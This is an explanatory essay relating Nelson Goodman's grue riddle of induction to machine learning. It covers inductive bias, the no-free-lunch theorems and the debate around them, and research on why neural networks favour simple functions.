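# Grue and machine learning: how learners generalize when many rules fit the same data

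## The grue problem and its machine-learning form

The new riddle of induction is a problem about generalizing from examples. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) raised it in a 1946 article and gave it its best-known form in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Goodman showed that the same observations support many general rules, which can contradict each other about unobserved cases. People nonetheless apply some of these rules to new cases and never consider others. Goodman called applying a rule to new cases "projection", and he called a predicate "projectible" if its observed instances support applying it to new cases. The riddle is what makes one predicate projectible and another not.

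Machine learning has a similar problem. A programmer gives a computer examples, and the computer returns a rule that fits them. Many other rules would have fit equally well, and some would behave quite differently in use, so something besides the examples must determine which rule the computer returns. The philosopher Buckner (2020) wrote in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that machine-learning researchers are confronting questions akin to Goodman's. The two problems differ, though, in one respect that matters a good deal in practice.

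### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

Goodman's riddle builds on David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that nothing can justify the inference from past regularities to future ones. Goodman accepted this and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), dismissed the demand for such a justification as a pseudo-problem. The remaining task was to describe which inductive inferences people accept as good, and logical form does not distinguish these from the ones people reject. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the generalization that all copper does, but finding that one man in this room is a third son does not support the generalization that all men in this room are, even though both inferences have the same form.

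In Goodman's main example, a gemologist examines many emeralds before some future time t and finds that every one is green. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. For emeralds examined before t, "this emerald is green" and "this emerald is grue" are true in exactly the same circumstances. So if the gemologist's observations support "all emeralds are green", they support "all emeralds are grue" to the same degree. Yet the green hypothesis predicts that the next emerald first examined after t will be green, and the grue hypothesis predicts that it will be blue. One can define infinitely many predicates of this sort, each with its own prediction.

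*The Simplest Hypothesis* (Harman, 1988) states the grue hypothesis as the claim that emeralds observed before the chosen date are always green and the rest are always blue. The hypothesis therefore does not require any emerald to change colour.

Goodman used a second predicate, bleen, to answer the natural objection that grue is artificial because its definition mentions a time and the definition of "green" does not. A thing is bleen if someone observes it before t and it is blue, or if nobody observes it before t and it is green. People whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen" could define our word "green" in the same way: a thing is green if someone observes it before t and it is grue, or if nobody observes it before t and it is bleen. In their language, the definition of "green" would mention a time. Because each language can define the other's words by the same recipe, neither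 syntax nor semantics singles out green as the basic predicate. To the further objection that "grue" merely abbreviates a longer expression, Harman replies that there is no objective way to tell when an expression is an abbreviation.

Goodman's own solution depends on past use. People have projected "green" many times and "grue" hardly ever, so "green" is better entrenched, and when two conflicting hypotheses have the same record, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. On his full definition, a hypothesis is projectible if it has supporting instances, no counterexamples and some cases left to examine, and if every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden by a better entrenched one. Harman saw a risk that the theory is trivial, since it may amount to the claim that we project the sort of predicates we have projected. It also gives no basis for choosing the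 very first projections, which is awkward for a learning program that starts with no history. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, reports that no solution has won wide acceptance after seventy years, and offers one of his own.

Other replies appeal to the world instead of to our habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) explains a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the world and not the interests of the people who classify. Such a grouping supports inference from some members to others. Gold is a standard example because all gold shares an atomic structure, whereas "footwear under $100", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, reflects only what a buyer wants to spend. If projectible predicates are the ones that follow natural kinds, then green may be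 better than grue for reasons that have nothing to do with language. W. V. Quine suggested that natural selection has given people a rough sense for such groupings. The computer scientist Aaronson (2011) writes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that people who define their basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions.

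Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, grants that past patterns can continue in many ways, which philosophers knew long before Goodman. He takes Goodman's new claim to be that no account of induction could ever discriminate between the continuations. That claim requires the two pairs of definitions to mirror each other perfectly, and Norton argues that this requirement defeats it. Whether or not he is right about emeralds, a learning program receives its inputs in one particular encoding and adjusts itself by one particular procedure, and these may treat a green-like rule and a grue-like rule differently.

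### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, the program receives a training set, which is a list of inputs, each paired with its correct output, or label. The inputs might be photographs and the labels the names of the things in them. The designer chooses a function class, which is the set of functions from inputs to outputs that the program can return. For a neural network, this is every function the network can compute under some setting of its adjustable numbers. A loss measures how far a function's outputs are from the labels. When the outputs are numbers, a common choice is the squared difference. Training searches the function class for a function with low average loss on the training set.

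The thesis *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) shows that minimizing training loss can produce a function that fits the training data best but fails to generalize. Designers therefore keep some examples out of training and measure the loss on them as a held-out test. They usually assume that training and test examples are independent draws from one probability distribution, the training distribution. If so, success on the held-out test is good evidence of success on further draws from that distribution, but no evidence about inputs that the distribution never produces. A difference between the training distribution and the cases a system meets in use is called a distribution shift.

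Inductive bias is whatever in a learner, apart from the data, makes it choose one fitting function over another. The term does not imply prejudice. In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than strict consistency with the training instances. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) reviews his argument that consistency with the data can never pick out a single generalization from the version space, his term for the set of available generalizations. A learner that went no further than the data could repeat the training examples but would have no answer for a new input, so some bias is unavoidable. That bias need not be a good one. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* points out that the version space includes at least one generalization that gets every new case wrong, and no bias beats any other when results are averaged over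 all possible target functions.

Designers build some of this bias in on purpose. The rest comes from the network's architecture, the optimization algorithm and the loss function. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) notes that researchers may not understand all of these effects well.

### Two curves through three points

Take a training set of three points, (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2). The function y = x fits them exactly. So does

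y = x + x(x−1)(x−2),

because at each of the three inputs one factor of the added product is zero. Both functions have a training loss of zero. At x = 3 the product equals 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, so the line predicts 3 and the cubic predicts 9.

Many functions besides these two fit the examples. Multiplying the product by any constant c gives a function that still fits but predicts 3 + 6c at x = 3, which can be any number. A fourth example at (3,3) would eliminate every value of c except zero, but one can then add c·x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3) to the line, which leaves the prediction at x = 4 just as open. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the data fit several rules that disagree about other cases. Working scientists know the problem too. Scorzato's example is an assumption about whether a measuring device was malfunctioning on a particular day. With enough assumptions of that kind, one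 can make almost any theory fit the record.

Harman used the same construction, with four points on the line 2X, and treated grue as a variant of it. The line corresponds to green and the cubic to grue. If the line is the true rule, the cubic gets every new case wrong, because its extra product is zero only at the three training inputs.

If the designer now restricts the function class to straight lines, only y = x survives, and two of the three points are enough to find it. The data alone could not have ruled out the other functions. A restriction can also make a model inaccurate. *The Technology of Outrage* gives the example of a straight-line model of a relationship that is really y = x², which stays inaccurate however much data it receives. In that case the designer at least sees a poor fit. If the cubic had been the true rule for our three points, the line would still have fitted all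 of them perfectly, and the error would have appeared only at some new input.

Most people prefer the line because it is simpler. Harman agrees that it is simpler, but argues that counting symbols is a poor measure of simplicity because new notation can make a complicated hypothesis short. For his own data, he defines an operation "$" that multiplies two numbers and adds the awkward product, which shortens the strange hypothesis to "2$X", as short as the ordinary one. Scorzato goes further and packs all of a theory's assumptions into one symbol, Ξ, so that the whole theory reads Ξ = 0. Harman proposes counting the steps of calculation a person needs to use the hypothesis. At X = 7, the ordinary hypothesis takes one multiplication and gives 14, while the strange one takes a string of operations and gives −130, and no change of notation removes those steps. This seems to me measurable in a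 way that symbol-counting is not, but it makes simplicity depend on who or what does the calculating. A claim that a learner prefers simple functions is therefore incomplete without a measure of simplicity.

*Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) measures how much bias a task requires. It starts from a probability distribution over a set of hypotheses and bases its measure on the probability that a hypothesis which fits the training set also does well on the test set. For the family of cubics, suppose that the line is the truth, that c is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 10, and that a prediction at x = 3 is good if it falls within 0.6 of the right answer. A good prediction then requires c to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, which is true of one per cent of the fitting functions. The learner needs something other than the three points to guide it to that one per cent.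 A different range for c would give a different figure, so the choice of hypotheses matters here much as the choice of basic predicates matters in Goodman's riddle.

### Whether more data would help

The three points leave the choice between line and cubic open, but they could do so for quite different reasons.

The training distribution may cover the whole range from 0 to 2, with only three inputs drawn so far. In that case, the learner's only problem is that it has too few examples from the right distribution. The line and the cubic differ within that range. For example, at x = 1.5 the line gives 1.5 and the cubic gives 1.125. More examples will therefore distinguish the two curves, and a reasonably large held-out test will show whether the learner chose the wrong one.

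The training distribution may also yield only the inputs 0, 1 and 2. A million more examples would then repeat the same three points, and so would the held-out test, so the line and the cubic would both score perfectly on it. The output at x = 3 could be measured, but the data collection never includes it. Similarly, a program might learn to tell emeralds from sapphires using photographs from a laboratory that always lays emeralds on white trays and sapphires on black ones. "Green stones are emeralds" and "stones on white trays are emeralds" would both fit every photograph the laboratory will ever supply, although one picture of an emerald on a black tray would be enough to distinguish the two rules.

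The remaining possibility is that x counts days and today is day 2. The rules then differ only on future days, so nobody can collect data that distinguishes them before tomorrow.

Strict grue belongs with the calendar case, but it is especially hard to resolve because no observation before t can decide between the green and grue hypotheses. They disagree only about emeralds that nobody observes before t. If a miner digs up a new emerald and looks at it before t, both hypotheses predict that it will be green. After t, a single newly found emerald will decide between them.

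Most machine-learning cases are like the tray example. The competing rules differ on inputs that the training distribution never produces, but someone could photograph, simulate or write down such an input now. As in Goodman's riddle, the data fit incompatible rules, and something other than the data determines which rule is chosen. Unlike in Goodman's riddle, the evidence that would decide between the rules can usually be collected. The difficulty is knowing what to collect. The designer has to suspect that the trays matter before photographing an emerald on a black one, and that photograph doesn't rule out any rival rule unrelated to trays.

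No gemologist is tempted to use grue, but a program may pick up the colour of a tray more easily than the colour of a small stone. The tray rule is wrong only because the designer wanted a program that sorts gems, and nothing in the photographs or their labels indicates that goal.

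## The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner's way of choosing among rules that fit the data works better than every other on every kind of problem. David Wolpert derived an early version for supervised learning in 1992 and a fuller one in 1996, and Cullen Schaffer published his own in 1994 as a "conservation law for generalization performance". A target function gives every possible input its correct label. If all possible target functions are weighted equally, every learner has the same average accuracy on inputs outside its training set. With two labels, that accuracy is one half, the same as a coin toss.

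### The proof

Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, and a target f gives each one its correct label, 0 or 1. A learner is any fixed procedure that takes a training set and returns a prediction for every input. For one fixed learner and one fixed set of training inputs, each target f has a partner f′ that agrees with f on the training inputs and disagrees with it on every other input.

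Suppose there are two possible labels, and let f′ be the target that agrees with f on the training inputs and disagrees with it on every unseen input. The learner receives the same training set under both targets, so it makes the same predictions. If it gets k of the u unseen inputs right under f, it gets the other u − k right under f′, so its average accuracy on unseen inputs across the two targets is one half. Reversing the unseen labels of f′ gives f again, so all the possible targets fall into such pairs, and the average over all of them is also one half.

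The proof applies to any learner, whether it is a large neural network or a program that finds a pattern in the data and then predicts the opposite. But the result depends on how error is measured. Wolpert counts only unseen inputs, because a learner can get the others right by memorizing them, and he counts each wrong label as one error. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) point out in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* that the result need not hold for other ways of scoring. If the labels are numbers from 0 to 10 and the loss is the squared difference, a learner that always answers 5 does better on average than one that always answers 10.

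### Five bowls of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or odorless, so three bits describe it and there are eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible targets.

Suppose a learner has the labels of five kinds. None of the four cold ones was tasty, and the hot, dull bowl without a smell was. Three hot kinds remain untasted, and eight targets fit the data. The learner concludes that all hot bowls are tasty. Its score depends on which of the eight targets is the true one:

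| Hot, dull, reeking | Hot, bright, no smell | Hot, bright, reeking | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| tasty | tasty | tasty | 3 |
| tasty | tasty | not tasty | 2 |
| tasty | not tasty | tasty | 2 |
| not tasty | tasty | tasty | 2 |
| tasty | not tasty | not tasty | 1 |
| not tasty | tasty | not tasty | 1 |
| not tasty | not tasty | tasty | 1 |
| not tasty | not tasty | not tasty | 0 |

The learner gets all three untasted bowls right in one target, two right in three targets, one right in three, and none right in one. That is 12 correct predictions over eight targets, a mean of 1.5. A learner with different predictions would match a different row in full, but its counts would be the same because the rows contain every combination of labels. The five tasted bowls could have been labeled in 32 ways, and each leaves eight targets with these same counts, so the mean over all 256 targets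 is also 1.5.

The target in the last row reverses every prediction the learner made, but it is easy to describe: a bowl is tasty if it is hot, dull and free of smell. A cook could find that rule as natural as "hot bowls are tasty". A target that contradicts all of a learner's predictions therefore need not be as contrived as grue.

Feedback between predictions does not help either. In another of Sterkenburg and Grünwald's examples, a person predicts each morning whether that day's bowl will be tasty and then eats it, for three days. Whatever method the person uses, it makes no mistakes in one of the eight possible histories, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one.

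The number of functions that fit the data grows quickly with the size of the problem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers functions from nineteen inputs to nineteen labels. After three observations, 19¹⁶ functions still fit, about 288 quintillion. For any unseen input, exactly one nineteenth of these functions assign each possible label, so any prediction has an average accuracy of one in nineteen across them.

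### Why cross-validation is no exception

A designer with several candidate learners usually chooses among them by cross-validation. The designer splits the training set into parts, trains each candidate on all the parts but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. The designer then picks the candidate with the fewest test errors, so the data seem to determine the bias.

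Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares a scientist who uses cross-validation, picking the candidate with the fewest test errors, with one who uses anti-cross-validation, picking the candidate with the most. Each scientist has a fixed list of candidates and a fixed rule for choosing among them, so each procedure as a whole maps a training set to predictions. Both procedures are therefore learners in the theorem's sense, and both average one half. The margins by which anti-cross-validation wins add up to the same total as the margins by which cross-validation wins.

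In the oatmeal case, every cross-validation split uses only the five tasted bowls. The eight remaining targets are identical on those five, so cross-validation selects the same candidate whichever target is true, and the counts are again 1, 3, 3 and 1.

Wolpert admits that no scientist would choose anti-cross-validation and that it is hard to construct a target on which it wins. He takes the universal trust in cross-validation as a sign that people share an assumption about which targets are likely, though nobody has managed to write that assumption down. He also notes that two learners with equal averages can still differ target by target, because one may sometimes win by a margin that the other never reaches. He speculates that comparing learners in this way might one day justify cross-validation.

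Past success on other problems doesn't exempt a learner from the theorems either. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from the nineteen inputs to the nineteen outputs. Every day the environment presents one input and kills each creature that answers wrongly. After three days, every survivor has answered all three inputs correctly. But if the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, only one in nineteen of these survivors gets through the fourth day, as if they were all guessing. The same counting applies when each input is a whole earlier problem and each label is the function that solved it. Evolution and experience can strengthen a bias, but the starting population or the first learner must already have one.

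### What the equal weights assume

Hardly anyone believes that all 256 oatmeal functions are equally likely, and Wolpert writes that the theorems should not be read as advocating that belief. In 2020 he interpreted the equal weights as a tool for studying other cases. Let P(f) be the probability that f is the true target. A learner's expected performance is then the sum, over all targets f, of P(f) times the learner's performance on f. This sum is called an inner product, and it is large when the learner does well on the probable targets. Wolpert describes such a learner as "aligned" with the distribution.

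For example, if "all hot bowls are tasty" has a probability of one half and the other seven targets share the rest equally, the learner in the table can expect 2.14 correct predictions out of three. If the reversed target gets the one half instead, the learner can expect only 0.86. The learner's average over all eight such distributions, one favouring each target, is again 1.5. Wolpert proves the general result that all learners have the same average performance over every possible P(f). To defend a particular learner, one therefore has to argue that the real world has the regularities that learner favours, not just that the world is more regular than a list of coin tosses.

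Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. With equal weights, the probability that a hot, bright bowl is tasty is one half before anyone tastes anything and still one half after five bowls, whatever they tasted like. The equal weights guarantee that seen cases carry no information about unseen ones. Rao and colleagues made the same criticism in 1995, calling equal weighting the definition of a universe in which learning is impossible. It is unsurprising that all learners tie in such a universe. Averaging over distributions applies the same assumption to the distributions themselves, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that a probability distribution over learning problems has a definite meaning.

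The criticism succeeds against the slogan that all learning algorithms are equivalent. It is less effective against Wolpert's 2020 reading, which requires only that a learner's success depend on its fit to the problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, but they deny that the user of an algorithm must explain how problems are distributed across the universe.

### A version without averages

The standard textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David (2014) contains a no-free-lunch theorem that makes no assumption about which targets are likely. If there are two labels and the training examples number at most half of the possible inputs, then for every learner there is a distribution of examples on which its expected error over all inputs, seen and unseen, is at least one quarter. Some other learner makes no errors on that same distribution.

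The figure of one quarter follows from the pairing argument. Suppose all inputs are equally likely. At least half of them never appear in training, and averaged over all targets, the learner is wrong on half of those, so its overall error averages at least one quarter. At least one target must produce an error at least as large as this average. The successful rival is a learner that returns that target whatever data it receives. The proof uses the average only to show that such a target exists, so the target's probability doesn't matter.

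In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) calls theorems of this kind absolute and proves several for learners that predict the next digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. For any such learner, one can build a sequence by writing down, at each step, the digit it does not predict. The learner gets every digit of this sequence wrong, although another learner could predict the sequence perfectly. In the simplest of Belot's settings, a learner succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. Every learner succeeds on a set of sequences that one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on, and fails on a set too large to number that way.

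The philosopher Hilary Putnam had used a similar construction in the 1960s and also concluded that, for any learning machine, one can build a second that learns everything the first can, plus the sequence the first failed to learn. Some learners in this setting are therefore strictly better than others, contrary to the slogan, though none is best.

### Hume or Goodman

Machine-learning researchers usually trace the theorems back to Hume, as Wolpert does in his 2020 chapter. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that they formalize Goodman's riddle instead. On his view, the trouble is that a learner can conclude anything from its data, rather than nothing, as in Hume. He uses the proof to show that "for every 'green' concept there is a 'grue' concept". For each concept C that the learner predicts well, he defines a concept C′ that agrees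 with C on the training set and is reversed everywhere else. C′ is the partner f′ from the pairing argument, and it has the same structure as grue.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) distinguishes the two philosophers in a similar way. Hume questioned whether the future will resemble the past, and Goodman added that someone must choose the respects in which it will, a choice that induction does not justify either.

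Lauc then restates the riddle in the form of the theorem. He measures a concept's projectibility by accuracy on new cases, and claims that any inductive strategy, averaged over all possible languages, scores one half. For example, suppose all examined emeralds are green, three emeralds remain unexamined, and the strategy is to expect every new emerald to fall under the same colour word as the old ones. A language could have a word that covers the examined emeralds and applies to each new emerald either if it is green or if it is blue, with the condition chosen separately for each. There are eight such words. "Green" is one of them, and "grue" is another if the three emeralds stay unexamined until after t. If all three are green, speakers who use "green" get three predictions right and speakers who use "grue" get none. Of the other six words, three lead to two correct predictions and three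 lead to one. The numbers of words that give three, two, one and no correct predictions are therefore 1, 3, 3 and 1, the same distribution as when the language is fixed and the world varies.

Lauc requires the set of languages to be either unrestricted or closed under permutation for the average to be one half. A set of functions is closed under permutation if shuffling the labels among the inputs of any function in the set gives another function in the set. With eight kinds of bowl, shuffling preserves the number of tasty kinds and can produce any arrangement with that number. So for each number of tasty kinds, a closed set must contain either all the functions with that number or none of them. The number can be anything from 0 to 8, so there are 2⁹ = 512 closed sets, out of 2²⁵⁶ sets of functions. Lauc notes that this fraction is tiny in general.

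The condition comes from work on search, where an algorithm looks for an input with a good value, and it is too weak for predicting labels. The pair "every bowl is tasty" and "no bowl is tasty" is closed under permutation, yet tasting one bowl is enough to label all eight kinds. Only the full set of 256 functions keeps every learner's average accuracy at one half for every choice of training inputs. Suppose a learner has seen seven of the eight kinds. For the average to stay at one half, reversing the eighth label must always give another function in the set. Any of the eight kinds could be the unseen one, so repeated reversals lead from any function to all the others. Almost any knowledge about the target therefore makes some learners better than others on average, though the learner one has may not be among the better ones.

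Lauc concedes that the riddle and the theorem differ in context and aim, but he thinks the biggest difference is scope, since Goodman constructs a single example while the theorem covers all learners and all concepts. Lauc treats this as a matter of presentation, but it affects what each argument has to assume. Goodman needs only one rival hypothesis that fits the evidence, and he doesn't have to say how probable it is. Someone who gives the grue hypothesis one chance in a million still has to explain why it deserves so little. The averaged theorem has to weight all concepts equally, and that assumption already rules out learning from experience. The theorem uses Goodman's construction, but its conclusion that past cases teach nothing about new ones is closer to Hume's. The textbook version matches the riddle better because it needs only one target on which the learner does badly.

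Sterkenburg and Grünwald also relate the theorems to Hume, but only to the first half of his argument, which shows that we can suppose induction will fail without contradiction. The theorems they discuss don't include the second half, that appealing to induction's past success would be circular. They add that the theorems bypass Goodman's question of description because they apply to every extrapolation rule, including ones that nobody would call inductive.

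Unlike green and grue, C and C′ differ on cases that someone could check today. A sixth bowl would cut the eight remaining targets to four. There would then be a new C′, reversed on the last two kinds, and no rival would remain after eight bowls. But there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, so there will always be unseen images on which a rival can differ.

### Learners that take a model as input

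In the theorems, a learner receives only data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main reply is that many standard algorithms also take a second input, the class of functions from which they may choose. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this class a model. The simplest example is empirical risk minimization, which returns the function in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training set. The designer supplies the bias by choosing the class.

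Such an algorithm comes with a guarantee relative to its class. Suppose the class has |F| functions and the n training examples are independent draws from the distribution on which the designer will later measure the error. Then the expected error of the returned function exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most

√(log |F| / 2n).

With 1,000 functions and 10,000 examples, the excess is at most about 1.9 percentage points. If the best function is wrong on 5 per cent of cases and the worst on 60 per cent, empirical risk minimization has an expected error below 7 per cent. An algorithm that returned the function with the most training errors would have an expected error above 58 per cent. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee relative to its list of candidates. In a simplified form, the candidates are trained on the first half of the data and compared on the second. With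 ten candidates and 10,000 examples, the expected error is then within about 1.5 percentage points of the best candidate's. Anti-cross-validation has an expected error close to the worst candidate's.

These guarantees hold for every target, so they also hold on average under equal weights, where the theorem makes all learners tie. The two results are consistent because under equal weights a class chosen in advance almost certainly contains nothing useful. Its best and worst functions are both wrong about half the time, so it hardly matters which one an algorithm finds. Wolpert's separate objection is that the guarantees describe a fixed target over many possible training sets, whereas a user has one training set and doesn't know the target. He maintains that getting from one situation to the other requires an assumption about P(f).

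Even if one accepts the guarantees, they give no reason to choose one class over another of the same size. Suppose one class contains "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are blue", and another contains "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are bleen". If the data are green emeralds examined before t, empirical risk minimization returns the green hypothesis from the first class and the grue hypothesis from the second. The guarantee is the same in both cases because each class has two members.

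Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point with nineteen inputs and arithmetic that wraps around at nineteen. One class contains the 361 straight lines, and another contains the 361 functions made by adding x³ − 4x² to each line. Each class has a member that fits the observations (4,4), (8,8) and (11,11) perfectly, but the two members disagree at 0. Ebtekar and colleagues tailored the second class to the data, but without a prior preference for lines the situation is still symmetric, since each class does well if it contains the truth and badly if the other does.

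A better measure of simplicity does not remove the difficulty. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, examines the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a function class can label in every possible way. It is eight for the class of all 256 oatmeal functions and one for each of the two emerald classes. A lower VC dimension gives a stronger guarantee. Unlike formula length, it does not depend on the notation used for the functions, although the choice of language matters again when the inputs are redescribed. But it measures whole classes, not the hypotheses in them, so it cannot rank green above grue. Sterkenburg concludes that the theory gives a reason to use a simple class but no way to choose which one.

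The reply therefore answers the slogan, but Goodman's question now applies to the choice of class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald largely accept this. They write that the designer must still justify the class, that the justification will rest on earlier inductions, and that this soon leads out of machine learning and back to the general problem of induction. A cook may restrict the class to rules about heat because heat mattered in earlier bowls, but grue-like substitutes for heat also fit those bowls. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) counts the choice of language as part of the inductive bias.

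Moving the question of justification to the assumptions built into a learner still has practical value. The philosopher Samir Okasha argues that many specific assumptions, each open to its own challenge, are less troubling than one enormous, untestable assumption that nature is uniform. If a designer states a function class, someone who knows the subject can at least dispute that choice.

Deep learning is hard to fit into this account, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge. A large neural network can represent practically any continuous function, so choosing the network as the function class rules out almost nothing. An enormous number of weight settings reach zero training error, and empirical risk minimization does not distinguish among them. The usual training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss on a few examples at a time, and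 it tends to reach only certain kinds of settings. The assumption that the designer was supposed to supply is therefore partly implicit in the training procedure.

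## Which functions a neural network favours

A network's weights determine the function it computes, but many settings of the weights compute the same function. If far more settings compute one function than another, a search through the weights will probably reach that function first. It should therefore be possible to see part of a network's inductive bias before training, by picking weights at random and looking at which functions they compute.

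### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis tried this on a very small network in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (2018). The network has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one binary output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so a function is a list of 128 output digits. There are 2¹²⁸ such lists, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them.

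In their largest run, they drew the weights ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one of them twice would be less than one in 10¹⁸, but some appeared many times. The counts fit a curve known as Zipf's law, on which the most frequent function has a probability of about 1.1 per cent, the second most frequent has half that probability, the third has a third of it, and so on. If the curve holds for every function, the most and least probable differ by 39 orders of magnitude. That figure is an extrapolation, since ten billion draws can reveal only the top ten or so of those orders. Drawing the weights from a different distribution changed the curve very little.

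Testing whether the frequent functions are simple requires a measure of simplicity. The standard theoretical measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in some fixed language that prints a given string. No algorithm can compute it in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated it with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is based on a file-compression method. They wrote out a function's 128 outputs in the numerical order of the inputs. The method cuts this string into words from left to right, ending each word as soon as it differs from everything earlier in the string. The alternating string 010101… has three words, which are 0, 1 and the rest of the string, which only repeats what came before. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, times the base-2 logarithm of the string's length (7 for a string of 128 outputs). The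 alternating string therefore scores 21. The two constant strings score 7 by definition.

Every function that appeared often had a low score. The probabilities stayed below a ceiling of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the complexity of the function f, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. The ceiling comes from algorithmic information theory, and the idea behind it is fairly intuitive. Anyone can describe a function by describing the network and then giving the function's place in the network's own ranking. The network takes few words to describe, and a function near the top of the ranking has a short place number, so a probable function must have a short description. The reasoning doesn't run the other way. It leaves room for simple functions that hardly ever appear, and it cannot show that a given network has any bias at all, which is why the counting was necessary.

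The researchers got similar results when they replaced Lempel-Ziv complexity with the length of a Boolean formula for the function, or with the share of inputs for which flipping a single digit changes the output. The balance of 0s and 1s, a cruder measure, did worse. It barely distinguishes the alternating string, which is simple and perfectly balanced, from most random strings, which are nearly balanced. Even among perfectly balanced target functions, the network made more errors on the complex ones.

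### From random weights to trained weights

In practice, people don't train networks by drawing random weights until some fit the data, so the experiment matters only if training favours similar functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the same network on 118 of the 128 rows of a target function, which left 1,024 functions that fit. They recorded how often training ended at each function and compared this with an estimate of how often random weights that fit the data would compute it. The two frequencies agreed closely, with some scatter. The researchers used two variants of stochastic gradient descent because the plain version did not reach zero error on this task. They call the result promising but not settled.

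If training does behave this way, it yields a guarantee for networks that rule out almost nothing. The guarantee for empirical risk minimization depended on the number of functions in the class, and 2¹²⁸ is far too many. One can replace that number with P(U), the probability that random weights label the entire training set U correctly. For m examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the expected error ε satisfies

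−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

A network whose bias suits the data has a larger P(U), and therefore a lower ceiling on its error. For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits sorted into two groups, the ceiling was 13.4 per cent and the actual error was 2.3 per cent. For small colour photographs, the ceiling was 48.5 per cent, barely better than random guessing, and the actual error was 32.0 per cent. As the researchers replaced more labels with random ones, P(U) fell by many orders of magnitude and both the ceiling and the error rose.

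### Weakening the bias

A network might generalize well because of something that accompanies its simplicity bias, rather than because of the bias itself. Testing this requires changing the bias while keeping everything else the same, which is difficult with the usual units. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, did this with tanh units, whose output levels off when their input is large. They built a ten-layer tanh network for the same seven inputs and varied the standard deviation of its initial weights. At a standard deviation of 1, the network has much the same bias as the one above. At 8, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs tend to get unrelated outputs.

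Mingard and colleagues then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 rows, which left 2⁶⁴ (about 18 quintillion) functions that fit. On simple targets, the version with larger weights made many more errors on the unseen rows. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that picked at random among the fitting functions did no better than chance on any target. The version with smaller weights usually returned a function simpler than the target, while the version with larger weights usually returned a more complex one. In another test, with 100 training rows, they collected 10,000 solutions. The smaller-weight version produced none with a complexity much above 70, and the larger-weight version produced none much below 70.

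The second version still has a large simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. That isn't enough to make simple functions more likely overall, because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each one shrinks as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. If the probability shrank only half as fast, each function at complexity 100 would be 2⁴⁰ times less probable than one at complexity 20, but there would be 2⁸⁰ times as many of them, so the network would be about a trillion times as likely to produce a function at complexity 100.

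The training examples eliminate functions that are often wrong, and the network's prior bias weights those that remain. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. If it is wrong on a tenth of the inputs, it fits all 64 of 64 random examples about once in 850 cases. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this probability, which depends on the target but not on the network, by each function's frequency under random weights, which depends only on the network. This let them predict quite accurately how complex the trained networks' functions would be, for both versions and several targets.

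The bias disappears only in a theoretical limit, where the network is infinitely wide and deep and its weights are infinitely spread out. The outputs for any two different inputs are then independent, so every list of labels is equally probable, which is the same equal weighting used in the no-free-lunch theorems. Real networks can move some way toward this limit. On handwritten digits and colour photographs, networks with more widely spread weights or more layers of tanh units made more errors.

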